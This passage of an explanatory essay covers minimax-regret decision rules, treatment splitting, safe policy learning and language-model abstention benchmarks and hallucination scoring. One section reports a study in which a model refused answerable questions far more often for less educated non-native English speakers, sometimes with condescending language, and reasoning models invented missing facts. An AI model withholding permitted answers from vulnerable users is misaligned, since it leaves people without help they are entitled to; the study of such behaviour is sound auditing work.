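The difference came mainly from changing the lotteries. When people in 30 countries valued nearly the same lotteries, the intervals for the two kinds of model were almost indistinguishable. When the researchers trained on one lottery and predicted another, the economic models' advantage was larger than in the main comparison. In one illustration, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree fitted to that case alone predicts $3 for every lottery, including one that pays at least $10. A model of risk aversion fitted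 to the same case predicts nearly $11 for that lottery, which is about right. The tree fails in the same way as the tree-based models of heating load, so the finding supports using a structured model where inputs will change, provided its structure is roughly correct.

A simpler version of the argument applies to a model that is already trained. If its accuracy is known at n hospitals and all the hospitals are exchangeable, a new one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the worst. With only A and B on record, there is a one-in-three chance that accuracy at C is below 0.70, the lower of their two accuracies. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 hospitals with known accuracy. The good and bad worlds still look identical at C, but we can use the records from other hospitals to estimate how likely a bad one is.

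Settings with data are often not a random sample. Andrews and colleagues mention trials of an energy-saving programme whose sites differed from others in ways related to the size of the effect. Hospitals that record and share outcomes may likewise be better run than C. To allow for this, an analyst can assume that the new setting's characteristics are at most Γ times more or less likely than under a random draw. The analyst then uses the worst value of e consistent with that limit and replaces n + 1 in the formula with n + Γ². With 44 settings, τ = 0.95 and Γ = 2, the guaranteed probability falls from 91% to 85%, and the error bound itself can also rise. As with the limit on concept shift for treatment rules, someone has to choose Γ without data from the new setting.

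## Deciding when the error rate is known only within bounds

An engineer with no labelled cases from hospital C may still assume that the model's error rate there lies between two limits, such as its rates at A and B. Planners face the same problem when the evidence shows only that a policy's effect lies somewhere between harm and benefit. One way to choose is minimax regret, the criterion Manski favours, which picks the option that could fall least far short of the best option in the worst case.

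### Splitting a population between two treatments

Suppose a new treatment changes the average outcome by somewhere between −L and U compared with the old one, and the planner gives it to a share d of people. If the effect is U, the people who miss out lose U each, so regret is (1 − d) × U. If the effect is −L, regret is d × L. Raising d lowers one of these and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

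(1 − d) × U = d × L, which gives d = U/(L + U)

The worst regret is then LU/(L + U).

With L = 0.1 and U = 0.3, the planner gives the new treatment to 75% of people, chosen at random, and the worst regret is 0.075. Giving it to everyone could lead to a regret of 0.1, and giving it to nobody could lead to a regret of 0.3. Manski compares the split to an investor's diversification. Splitting guarantees that some people get the worse treatment but avoids giving it to everyone.

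Manski applies the same reasoning to drug doses. Cancer trials commonly compare the highest tolerable dose with no drug, so they provide no direct evidence on a half dose. Manski bounds the half dose's value by assuming that a higher dose never makes a drug less effective and never reduces its side effects. Suppose the full dose is worth 0.60 and the half dose between 0.50 and 0.75. Under minimax regret, a health agency would give the untested half dose to 60% of patients and the full dose to the rest. A doctor with a single patient can't divide treatment this way and would choose the half dose, because its largest possible regret is 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the full dose.

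### Adding the option to withhold

The formula extends to a planner who can also withhold the decision, although Manski's paper does not take this step. Suppose withholding has a regret of c whatever the effect turns out to be. For example, a study might reveal the effect before anyone needs treatment, at a cost of c per person. If the planner withholds for a share w of people and splits the rest in the best proportion, the worst regret is

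w × c + (1 − w) × LU/(L + U)

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so no mixture can be lower than the smaller one. The planner should withhold for everyone if c is below LU/(L + U), and for nobody if it is above. With L = 0.1 and U = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.075, so the study is worth buying at 0.05 per person but not at 0.09.

For a range of a given width, the cut-off is highest when the range is centred on zero, so that the evidence favours neither option. A range from −0.2 to 0.2 has a cut-off of 0.10, while one from −0.04 to 0.36 has a cut-off of 0.036.

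### A model at hospital C

The same formula applies to a model if we treat answering as the new treatment and abstaining as the old one. Suppose the error rate at C is between 0.05 and 0.30 and the loss from abstaining is 0.20. Compared with abstaining, answering reduces the loss by 0.15 per case at the lower error rate and increases it by 0.10 at the higher one. So U = 0.15, L = 0.10, and the share of cases to answer is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10) = 60%.

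| Rule | Regret if the error rate is 0.05 | Regret if the error rate is 0.30 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always abstain | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Answer 60% of cases at random | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These limits match the good and bad worlds described earlier, and answering at random divides the regret evenly between them.

Abstaining always has a loss of C, or 0.20, but its regret could be anything from 0 to 0.15. Collecting labels is the equivalent of the study. Suppose the hospital expects 10,000 cases. The system abstains on the first 200 while staff check whether its answers would have been right, and checking each case counts as half an error. The system then answers or abstains on all the rest, depending on the measured error rate. The early abstentions have a regret of at most 30, and the checking adds 100. The measured rate could still lead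 to the wrong choice, which adds at most about 50 on average. The worst-case total is about 180, or 0.018 per case, far below 0.06. With only 1,000 cases, the same pilot would have a worst-case regret of about 0.13 per case, so choosing at random whether to answer would be better.

The result also depends on limits that nobody has measured at hospital C. According to Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. Manski therefore recommends starting with weak assumptions, then adding stronger ones and reporting how the conclusions change. With the price still at 0.20, the analysis for C might look as follows.

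| Assumption about C | Error rate | Share to answer | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 20% | 0.16 |
| The model is right at least half the time | 0 to 0.50 | 40% | 0.12 |
| C is no better than A and no worse than B | 0.05 to 0.30 | 60% | 0.06 |
| C is within 3 points of A | 0.02 to 0.08 | 100% | 0 |

The drop in regret shown in the last column is real only if the assumptions are true. If the system answers 60% of cases and the error rate is actually 0.50, regret is 0.18, three times the supposed worst case.

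### Averages and worst cases

A Bayesian planner assigns a probability to each possibility and minimises the average loss. If error rates of 0.05 and 0.30 are equally likely at C, the average is 0.175, which is below the loss from abstaining, so the system should answer every case. If the higher rate has a probability above 0.6, the system should abstain on every case. Manski notes that a Bayesian who adds up people's welfare never gains by splitting cases between answering and abstaining, although a risk-averse one may.

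If the probabilities are right, the Bayesian choice has the lowest average regret. With equal odds, answering everything has an average regret of 0.05, compared with 0.06 for answering 60% at random. Manski prefers minimax regret when nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities. But choosing the bounds also takes judgement, because an engineer who sets the upper bound at 0.30 treats an error rate of 0.31 as impossible, which can be harder to defend than calling it unlikely.

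A maximin planner picks the option with the best worst outcome. At C, answering could lose 0.30 per case and abstaining always loses 0.20, so the system abstains on every case. It would also abstain on every case if the error rate were between 0.001 and 0.201, even though answering could then lose 0.199 less than abstaining and at most 0.001 more. Under minimax regret, it would answer 99.5% of those cases.

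Maximin can even make evidence irrelevant, as Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) proved in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. If the old policy's outcome is known and the new policy might be harmful, never adopting the new policy is an optimal maximin rule, whatever the data show. This is because a planner who follows the data will sometimes adopt a harmful policy after a misleading result.

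Montiel Olea and colleagues also show why planners need some criterion of this kind. When data cannot settle whether an effect is positive, even an eccentric rule has no alternative that does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. A planner therefore can't eliminate any rule without deciding how to weigh the states against one another.

### Why the best rules sometimes randomise

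Manski's formula treats the limits as known, but in practice they often come from noisy studies of other populations. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a country where a policy has not been trialled. The policy's effect there may differ by up to b from its effect in the most similar country with a trial, where the estimate has standard error σ. If b is below about 1.25σ, the best rule under minimax regret is to adopt the policy if a weighted sum of the available estimates is positive, without randomising. If b is well above that level, infinitely many rules achieve the lowest worst-case regret, and all of them randomise for at least some results.

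The difference comes from noise in the estimate. Suppose the true effect in the similar country is just above zero, so the effect in the new country could be almost b in either direction. A very noisy estimate will be positive about half the time, so "adopt if positive" works much like a coin flip. A precise estimate will nearly always be positive, so the planner will nearly always adopt, even though the effect in the new country could be close to −b. Randomising on purpose replaces the randomness that a noisy estimate would have provided, and can cut the worst regret from about b to b/2.

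Montiel Olea and colleagues identify the rule that randomises least within a broad class. Under this rule, the share of people who get the new policy rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% as the estimate goes from −ρ to ρ, where ρ is somewhat below b. With b = 0.10 and σ = 0.04, ρ is about 0.099. At an estimate of 0.05, about 75% of people get the new policy, the same share that Manski's formula gives for a range from −0.05 to 0.15. At an estimate of 0.12, everyone gets it, but another rule with the same worst regret would keep about 4% of people on the old policy, so two planners with the same data and criterion can act differently.

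Randomising is hard to defend to the people affected. Manski reports that it is controversial because it seems to violate the principle of treating equals equally, and replies that everyone has the same chance beforehand, even if their treatments end up different. At hospital C, one patient would get an immediate prediction while another with an identical record waited for a doctor. If the hospital insists on treating both the same way, its best option is to answer every case, which raises the worst regret from 0.06 to 0.10. Replacing the coin flip with an irrelevant detail such as date of birth would be no fairer.

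Splitting also produces evidence, because each year's random split is an experiment. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. Suppose the first year's outcomes narrow the range of possible effects from between −0.1 and 0.3 to between −0.02 and 0.18. The share treated then rises from 75% to 90%, and the worst regret falls from 0.075 to 0.018. The planner doesn't ask first-year patients to sacrifice anything for later patients, because the split was already the best choice by this criterion. The evidence from splitting is less of an advantage for predictions, because staff can learn the model's accuracy by checking withheld predictions against patients' outcomes, without randomizing which predictions to give.

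### Job training in countries without a trial

Ishihara and Kitagawa (2026), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, used minimax regret to assess whether to offer job training to women aged 25 and over in Japan, the UK and Peru. They extrapolated from 14 estimates of how job training affects employment, taken from randomised trials in eight other countries.

They assumed that effects differ more between populations that are less alike in sex, age, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, economic growth and unemployment. They considered only rules that use a weighted sum of the estimates to decide whether to adopt the programme everywhere or nowhere. They then found the weights that minimise the worst-case regret, and compared the results with those from two common ways of combining studies.

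| Estimated rise in employment rate | Minimax regret weights | Weights that minimise worst squared error | Hierarchical Bayesian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.059 | 0.046 | 0.029 |
| UK | 0.078 | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| Peru | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

If training costs $1,500 per person and a year's salary is $30,000, the programme has to raise employment by 0.05 to pay for itself. A planner would adopt it in Japan using the minimax regret weights, but not using either of the other two sets of weights. Minimax regret gives more weight to the most similar population, even if its estimate is noisy. For Japan, more than 60% of the weight is on a single US estimate of 0.071, which has a standard error of 0.046.

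That makes the case for Japan weak. The combined estimate exceeds the cost by only 0.009, and its standard error is at least 0.028. The rule still gives a yes or no, because Ishihara and Kitagawa don't include an option to withhold. Their formula implies a worst regret for Japan of at most about 0.013, or roughly $400 per woman. By the earlier calculation, a Japanese trial that settled the question would be better if it cost less than this per eligible woman, including what women lost while waiting. One trial, spread over a large population, could easily cost that little.

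The results also depend on how quickly effects are allowed to change as populations become less alike. Ishihara and Kitagawa chose this rate by predicting each study from the others, which gave the right sign for 11 of the 14 estimates. They acknowledge that no theory justifies this method, but the recommendations stayed the same at all the higher rates they tried. They also do not correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, which could make the programme look better than it is.

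Randomising would not have helped in this application, because b was below 1.25σ for all three countries. Ishihara and Kitagawa also proved that, in this kind of problem, refusing to randomise at most doubles the worst regret. When b is 2σ, refusing increases the worst regret by at most about 5%. A planner who considers random treatment unfair can therefore often avoid it with little increase in the worst regret, unless the evidence is precise but comes from a very different population.

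### Keeping the existing policy

Some planners want assurance that a new rule will not do worse than the old one. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) designed a method to provide this assurance and applied it to the risk scores that help US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial.

These scores follow fixed rules, which leaves gaps in the data. Suppose a court warns the judge about every defendant with a score of 4 or more. Its records then include no defendants who scored 3 with a warning or 4 without one. Methods that reweight outcomes by the chance of each option can't work here, because that chance is always 0 or 1. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead use assumptions about how outcomes vary to bound the value of each possible change to the rule, and make a change only if the worst value within the bounds is an improvement.

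For example, dropping the warning at a score of 4 might improve the average outcome by 0.01 to 0.05, while adding one at a score of 3 might change it by −0.04 to 0.10. The method would drop the warning at 4 and leave the rule at 3 unchanged. Under Manski's criterion, the court would instead warn the judge about 71% of defendants with a score of 3, chosen at random.

Both approaches minimise worst-case regret, but Ben-Michael and colleagues measure it against the existing policy, while Manski measures it against the best policy. The records already show how the existing policy performs, so minimising the largest shortfall against it is the same as maximising the worst possible outcome, which makes Ben-Michael and colleagues' method a form of maximin. It avoids the extreme result of Montiel Olea and colleagues because it applies maximin to the range that remains after the planner has seen the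 data. It also lets the planner limit the probability that sampling error leads to a worse policy than the existing one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a field experiment on pre-trial risk scores to derive new rules for classifying defendants and making recommendations to judges. The new rules are as transparent as the existing ones and could lead to better outcomes at a lower cost. This improvement is estimated from the experiment, not observed in courts that adopted the new rules. The estimate depends on the extrapolation assumptions and on how someone weighs a crime by a released defendant against needless detention.

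The method protects people only from changes that make things worse, and the existing policy may already be harming them. In the example, keeping the current rule for a score of 3 has a worst-case regret of 0.10, and adding the warning reduces it to 0.04. The method still keeps the current rule, because it requires proof that a change helps but no proof that the existing rule does. The court then never gets the missing evidence, since no defendant with a score of 3 receives a warning. A court that suspects its current rule is harmful could test the alternative on a random share of cases, which would reduce its worst-case regret and provide that evidence.

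## Getting language models to say that they do not know

A mortality model either gives a risk or refers the patient, but a language model writes free text and can abstain in several ways. It can refuse, give a hedged or partial answer, or ask for missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The model should ask what the dog weighs. When a language model abstains, the question usually goes back to the user, who has to find the missing fact, look elsewhere or give up.

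Free text also makes abstentions harder to count. Kirichenko and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each response was an abstention. This judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models in such tests may come from the judge's errors.

### Three confidence scores for free text

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" works like an image classifier's highest class probability. In free text, the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" 0.4, the two add up to 0.9 for the same answer, which neither number shows alone.

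Checking whether samples agree avoids this problem. An engineer asks the same question several times and groups the responses by meaning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The disagreement would have revealed that the model was guessing. But repeated sampling takes more compute, and it misses errors that the model makes every time.

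The engineer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes little extra work, but the model may use only a few values. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, put 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model's stated confidence clustered at values such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 reduced coverage only from 63.7% to 63.0%, but raising it to 0.92 cut coverage to 17.3%. An operator who wanted to answer 40% of questions would have to choose at random among answers with the same stated confidence.

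An engineer needs labelled answers to set a threshold with a guarantee for any of the three scores. The threshold also depends on the wording of the instructions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports that recalibration can restore its guarantees after the prompt changes.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace language models' confident errors partly to their initial training, in which they learn to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how much is missing from the text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has learned the text well to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A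 model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text poorly.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers judge their models by benchmarks that mostly discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A guess with a 30% chance, for example, has an expected score of 0.3.

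A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If the model is right with probability p and a wrong answer loses k points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × k

This is positive when p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence target t, the tester sets k = t/(1 − t). The table shows the expected score from answering, while abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (target 0.50) | Penalty of 3 (target 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (target 0.90) |
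|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining, when scores are scaled so that a right and a wrong answer differ by 1.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence target in each question's instructions. Otherwise the model has to guess how the tester weighs errors against abstentions, and no single model will be best for every tester. A tester can also ask the same questions at several stated targets and check how the error rate changes. They want these targets in the main benchmarks, because a separate test of hallucination (confident false statements) has little influence if most other tests reward guessing.

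They did not test the proposal. It also depends on how well the model estimates its own accuracy. If a model is 90% confident at hospital B but right only 70% of the time, it will still answer when the target is 80%.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has since moved in this direction. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the components of its main index, which include a test that penalises wrong answers. Another of its indexes includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. The original exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining.

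### How often the newest models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.50. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46 but the highest accuracy, 68%. These figures imply the following results per 100 questions, rounded after calculation.

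| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68 | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 59 | 54 | 18 |

Fable is better for someone who can easily check and discard wrong answers, and Carbon is better for someone who can't. The last column assumes that neither model changes its behaviour, although Fable might decline more often if its instructions included the higher penalty.

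A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in these results, at 4%. But on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

Scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored just above zero in November 2025. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* then reported a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with 54% of answers right, which implies that about 41% were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 33 in a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. Between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of right answers rose by only about 5 points, while the share of wrong answers fell by about 36. Most of the improvement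 in the score came from fewer wrong guesses, although the newer test hides some of the gain in knowledge because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places for accuracy. Accuracy alone does not measure how often either model guesses wrongly instead of declining.

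### Questions with no definite answer

A model may detect that it can't recall a date but fail to detect that a question omits a fact needed to answer it, such as a dog's weight. AbstentionBench tests whether models can detect unanswerable questions, using over 35,000 of them from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion or events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary facts or don't make clear what the user wants. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

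Researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. The share ranged from nearly all on one dataset of unknown facts to almost none on a medical dataset. Model size made little difference. Versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average abstention rates.

Training models to reason step by step made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to control for other design differences. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. One of the reasoning models, s1.1, was nevertheless more accurate than its predecessor on answerable questions. Raising its reasoning limit from 512 to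 4,096 tokens improved accuracy further, but left abstention unchanged on one set of maths problems and reduced it on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. This is more hopeful than the case of hospital C, because the model already has the information it needs to abstain.

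Kirichenko and colleagues tested saved versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models, after each stage of training. Learning from example responses and from preferences between responses generally increased abstention. But when a question lacked necessary facts, abstention fell sharply as soon as the model began learning from example responses, perhaps because few of those examples had missing facts. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention, perhaps because it used the same kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

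### Prompting and training for better abstention

A prompt can recover some of the lost abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when the model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often on unanswerable questions, without a large increase in needless abstentions. But the instructions described the same kinds of question as the benchmark, so the result does not show that they would help with other kinds.

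Their prompt also set no numerical target. Kalai and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues (2025) with an earlier attempt to state penalties in the prompt, but don't report how well it worked. Kirichenko and colleagues cite evidence that further training can improve a model's stated confidence, but they also cite several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over well to new tasks. A developer who trains a model towards a 0.75 target on general-knowledge questions would therefore need to check it again on medical questions.

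### Does confidence fall when the evidence is removed?

Ortiz tested a change of conditions by having Gemini 2.0 Flash answer the same 300 questions with 15 to 18 frames per video and then with 6. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that it does not detect when it lacks the answer.

| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate when answering nearly everything | 23.6% | 27.4% |
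| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

These results support a milder conclusion. With 67% fewer frames, accuracy fell by about 4 points and average confidence by about 3. Ortiz compares the small drop in confidence with the large drop in frames, but calibrated confidence should follow accuracy, and many questions need only a few frames. With the fixed threshold, the system answered fewer questions and kept the same error rate, which is what an operator would want. In the paper's main example of overconfidence, the model misjudged how one dog was holding another down, but its confidence was 0.70, so a threshold of 0.71 would have withheld the answer.

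Ortiz's case is stronger for token probabilities. In a separate test, where the model wrote only a letter, accuracy was 82.4% with all the frames and the average probability of the chosen letter was 0.871. With 6 frames from the first half of each video, accuracy fell to 77.3% but the average probability fell only to 0.861. With 6 frames from the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and the average probability was 0.872. With 300 questions, chance could explain some of these drops in accuracy. Still, an operator with access to both scores has some reason to prefer the stated percentage when evidence may be missing.

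An engineer could instead measure the evidence with a separate model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) used a language model to split a scientific claim or question into the conditions that must hold. A second model then scored how strongly the available text supported or contradicted each condition. The system's confidence was the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition. The researchers tested this with six language models on two datasets, using the same settings for checking evidence.

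The paper reports that abstaining greatly reduced errors on both datasets, but its table shows this only for SciFact, a set of scientific claims. There, the error rate fell from about 60% when the system answered everything to about 51% when it answered 80%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the error rate rose for all six models, by between 0.6 and 4.5 points. One possible reason is that strong evidence on one condition gives the system high confidence even when there is no evidence on another.

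The SciFact result is also hard to interpret. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system gave the same default answer to every claim and was right 100% of the time. A second measure, averaged over the three possible labels, was one third, as happens when only one label occurs in the data. If every claim tested had the same correct label, the improvement is little evidence that the system can tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

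### Withholding answers because of who is asking

A model can also decline a question it can answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B refused these users no more often than they did without a biography.

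The refusals did not reflect a lack of knowledge, because Claude answered some of the same questions correctly for other users. It avoided topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks with less educated users from Iran or Russia. Some refusals sounded like honest uncertainty, including one in which Claude declined to guess because the terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

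The models could also be less accurate when they did answer. On the questions about misconceptions, all three did significantly worse for less educated users than with no biography, so these users got fewer correct answers even from the two models that rarely refused.

An auditor can separate justified abstention from this kind of withholding by keeping the question fixed and changing only the description of the user. If the right answer is the same for everyone, as in a science exam, the model's chance of being right should not depend on who is asking. A difference is justified when the description changes the right answer, as when a patient mentions an allergy.

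The harm done by errors and abstentions can also differ between users. If an abstention does 0.20 times as much harm as an error, the threshold for answering is 0.80. The threshold rises to 0.90 if a user is less able to spot mistakes and an error does twice as much harm. But if that user also has nobody else to ask, abstaining may do twice as much harm as well, which brings the threshold back to 0.80. A developer who wants to protect less educated users by withholding answers therefore has to consider where else they would get the information.

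Benchmarks that penalise only wrong answers will not detect this problem, because a refusal lowers the hallucination rate whether the model lacked the answer or withheld it from a particular group. The auditor also needs to compare coverage between users, as with the loan applicants in the earlier example.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that their setup was unusual and that the biographies they generated may have exaggerated the results by relying on stereotypes. The models also date from 2024, so the refusal rates may not apply to current ones. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it on a new model, including one that stores facts about its users between conversations.

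All the study's questions were in English, so it shows how models treat people who write English as a second language, not how well models answer in other languages. If a fact appears often in English text but once or never in another language, Kalai and colleagues' argument gives a reason to expect more errors in that language, unless the model carries the fact over from English. The model's confidence may or may not fall to match. To find out, an auditor could have speakers of each language translate the same set of questions, then compare confidence, accuracy and coverage within each language. Pooled results could hide overconfidence in a language with few users, as they did for hospital B.

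## Adding up what an abstention rule costs in regret

An abstention rule incurs regret when it answers a case it should have abstained on, or abstains on one it should have answered. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, abstaining counts as a loss of c, and a case has error probability e. Answering has a regret of e − c if e is above c, and abstaining has a regret of c − e if e is below c. The sum over all cases is the rule's total regret relative to an ideal rule that knows every e.

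To reduce that total, an engineer needs to know its four parts. The first two are wrong answers the system should have withheld and needless abstentions. Even the best rule the system is allowed to use, with the true penalty and unlimited data, may produce both, because its inputs don't separate the cases where it should answer from those where it should abstain. Misjudging the penalty adds a third part, and estimating the rule from limited data adds a fourth. The table gives an example of each from the two hospitals, where the model's error rate is 0.05 in A and 0.30 in B.

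| Part | Example | Regret per case |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that it should have withheld | At a price of 0.20, a rule that sees only the confidence score answers everything, including B's cases | 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.020 |
| Needless abstentions | At a price of 0.08, the same rule abstains on everything, including A's cases | 0.8 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 0.024 |
| Misjudged price | Staff use a price of 0.20 when it is really 0.35, so the system abstains in B | 0.2 × (0.35 − 0.30) = 0.010 |
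| Limited data | At a price of 0.20, a small sample makes B look safe 3.5% of the time | 0.035 × 0.020 = 0.0007 |

The parts of the regret can offset each other. If staff set the penalty for abstaining too high, the system answers B's cases when it should abstain. An unlucky sample that makes it abstain on those cases then reduces the loss.

A small mistake in the abstention threshold adds little regret, because it changes the decision only for cases whose error probability lies between the chosen threshold and the correct one. For example, a designer who relied on the clinicians' unaided error rate in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues would set the threshold about 0.07 too low. If error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, this affects 14% of cases and adds an average regret of 0.035 to each, or about 0.005 per case overall. Doubling the mistake would quadruple the regret.

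### The two hospitals at a price of 0.20

Hospital A supplies 80% of the cases and B supplies 20%. The table shows the loss per case both when B's error rate is 0.30, as in the original example, and when it equals A's.

| Rule | Loss if B's error rate is 0.30 | Regret | Loss if B's error rate is 0.05 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Abstain only in B | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
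| Abstain everywhere | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Abstaining everywhere is by far the worst choice in both columns, because most of the cases come from a hospital where the model works well. The choice between the other two rules depends on B's error rate, because abstaining in B lowers regret by 0.02 per case if the model is bad there and raises it by 0.03 if the model is good there.

### What 20 labels are worth

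Suppose staff label 20 random cases from B, and the system abstains on all later cases there if it got three or more of the 20 wrong. The table shows the regret per later case in B for this rule and for a cut-off of four errors, which matches the penalty for abstaining because 4/20 = 0.20.

| True error rate in B | Wrong decision, cut-off of three | Expected regret | Wrong decision, cut-off of four | Expected regret |
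|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 0.011 | 1.6% | 0.002 |
| 0.12 | 43.7% | 0.035 | 21.3% | 0.017 |
| 0.30 | 3.5% | 0.004 | 10.7% | 0.011 |

If the error rate must be either 0.05 or 0.30, the worst expected regret is about 0.011 with either cut-off, compared with at least 0.06 without labels. Suppose checking a case counts as half an error, as in the earlier pilot at hospital C. The 20 labels then count as at most 13 errors, including the regret from abstaining while staff collect them, and the reduction in regret offsets this within about 270 later cases.

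If the true error rate could be anything, a cut-off of three is too strict. Its worst expected regret is 0.035, at a true rate of about 0.12, where the system should answer but often abstains. With a cut-off of four, the worst is about 0.018. Neither is very large, because with 20 labels the rule most often chooses wrongly when the error rate is close to the level at which answering and abstaining are equally good, and a wrong choice there adds little regret.

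### Regret against which rule?

Published regret bounds are hard to compare because they measure regret against different rules. Breza and colleagues use the best rule that may also abstain, with the same penalty σ² for abstaining. Sawarni and colleagues use the best permitted rule that never abstains, which they note is standard in research on abstention.

In the two-hospital example, the best rule that never abstains has a loss of 0.10, and the best abstaining rule has a loss of 0.08. A system that always answered would have zero regret against the first rule and 0.02 per case against the second. A system that abstained only in B would have a regret of −0.02 per case against the first rule and zero against the second. A regret bound against the best rule that never abstains therefore doesn't show that a system is approaching the best abstaining rule, however fast the bound shrinks.

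The method of Sawarni and colleagues does not necessarily learn faster than that of Breza and colleagues, even though its bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and the other's in proportion to 1/√N. The n is a number of people, while the N is a number of types. The first bound also concerns outcomes plus a bonus, while the second concerns squared errors in predicted effects.

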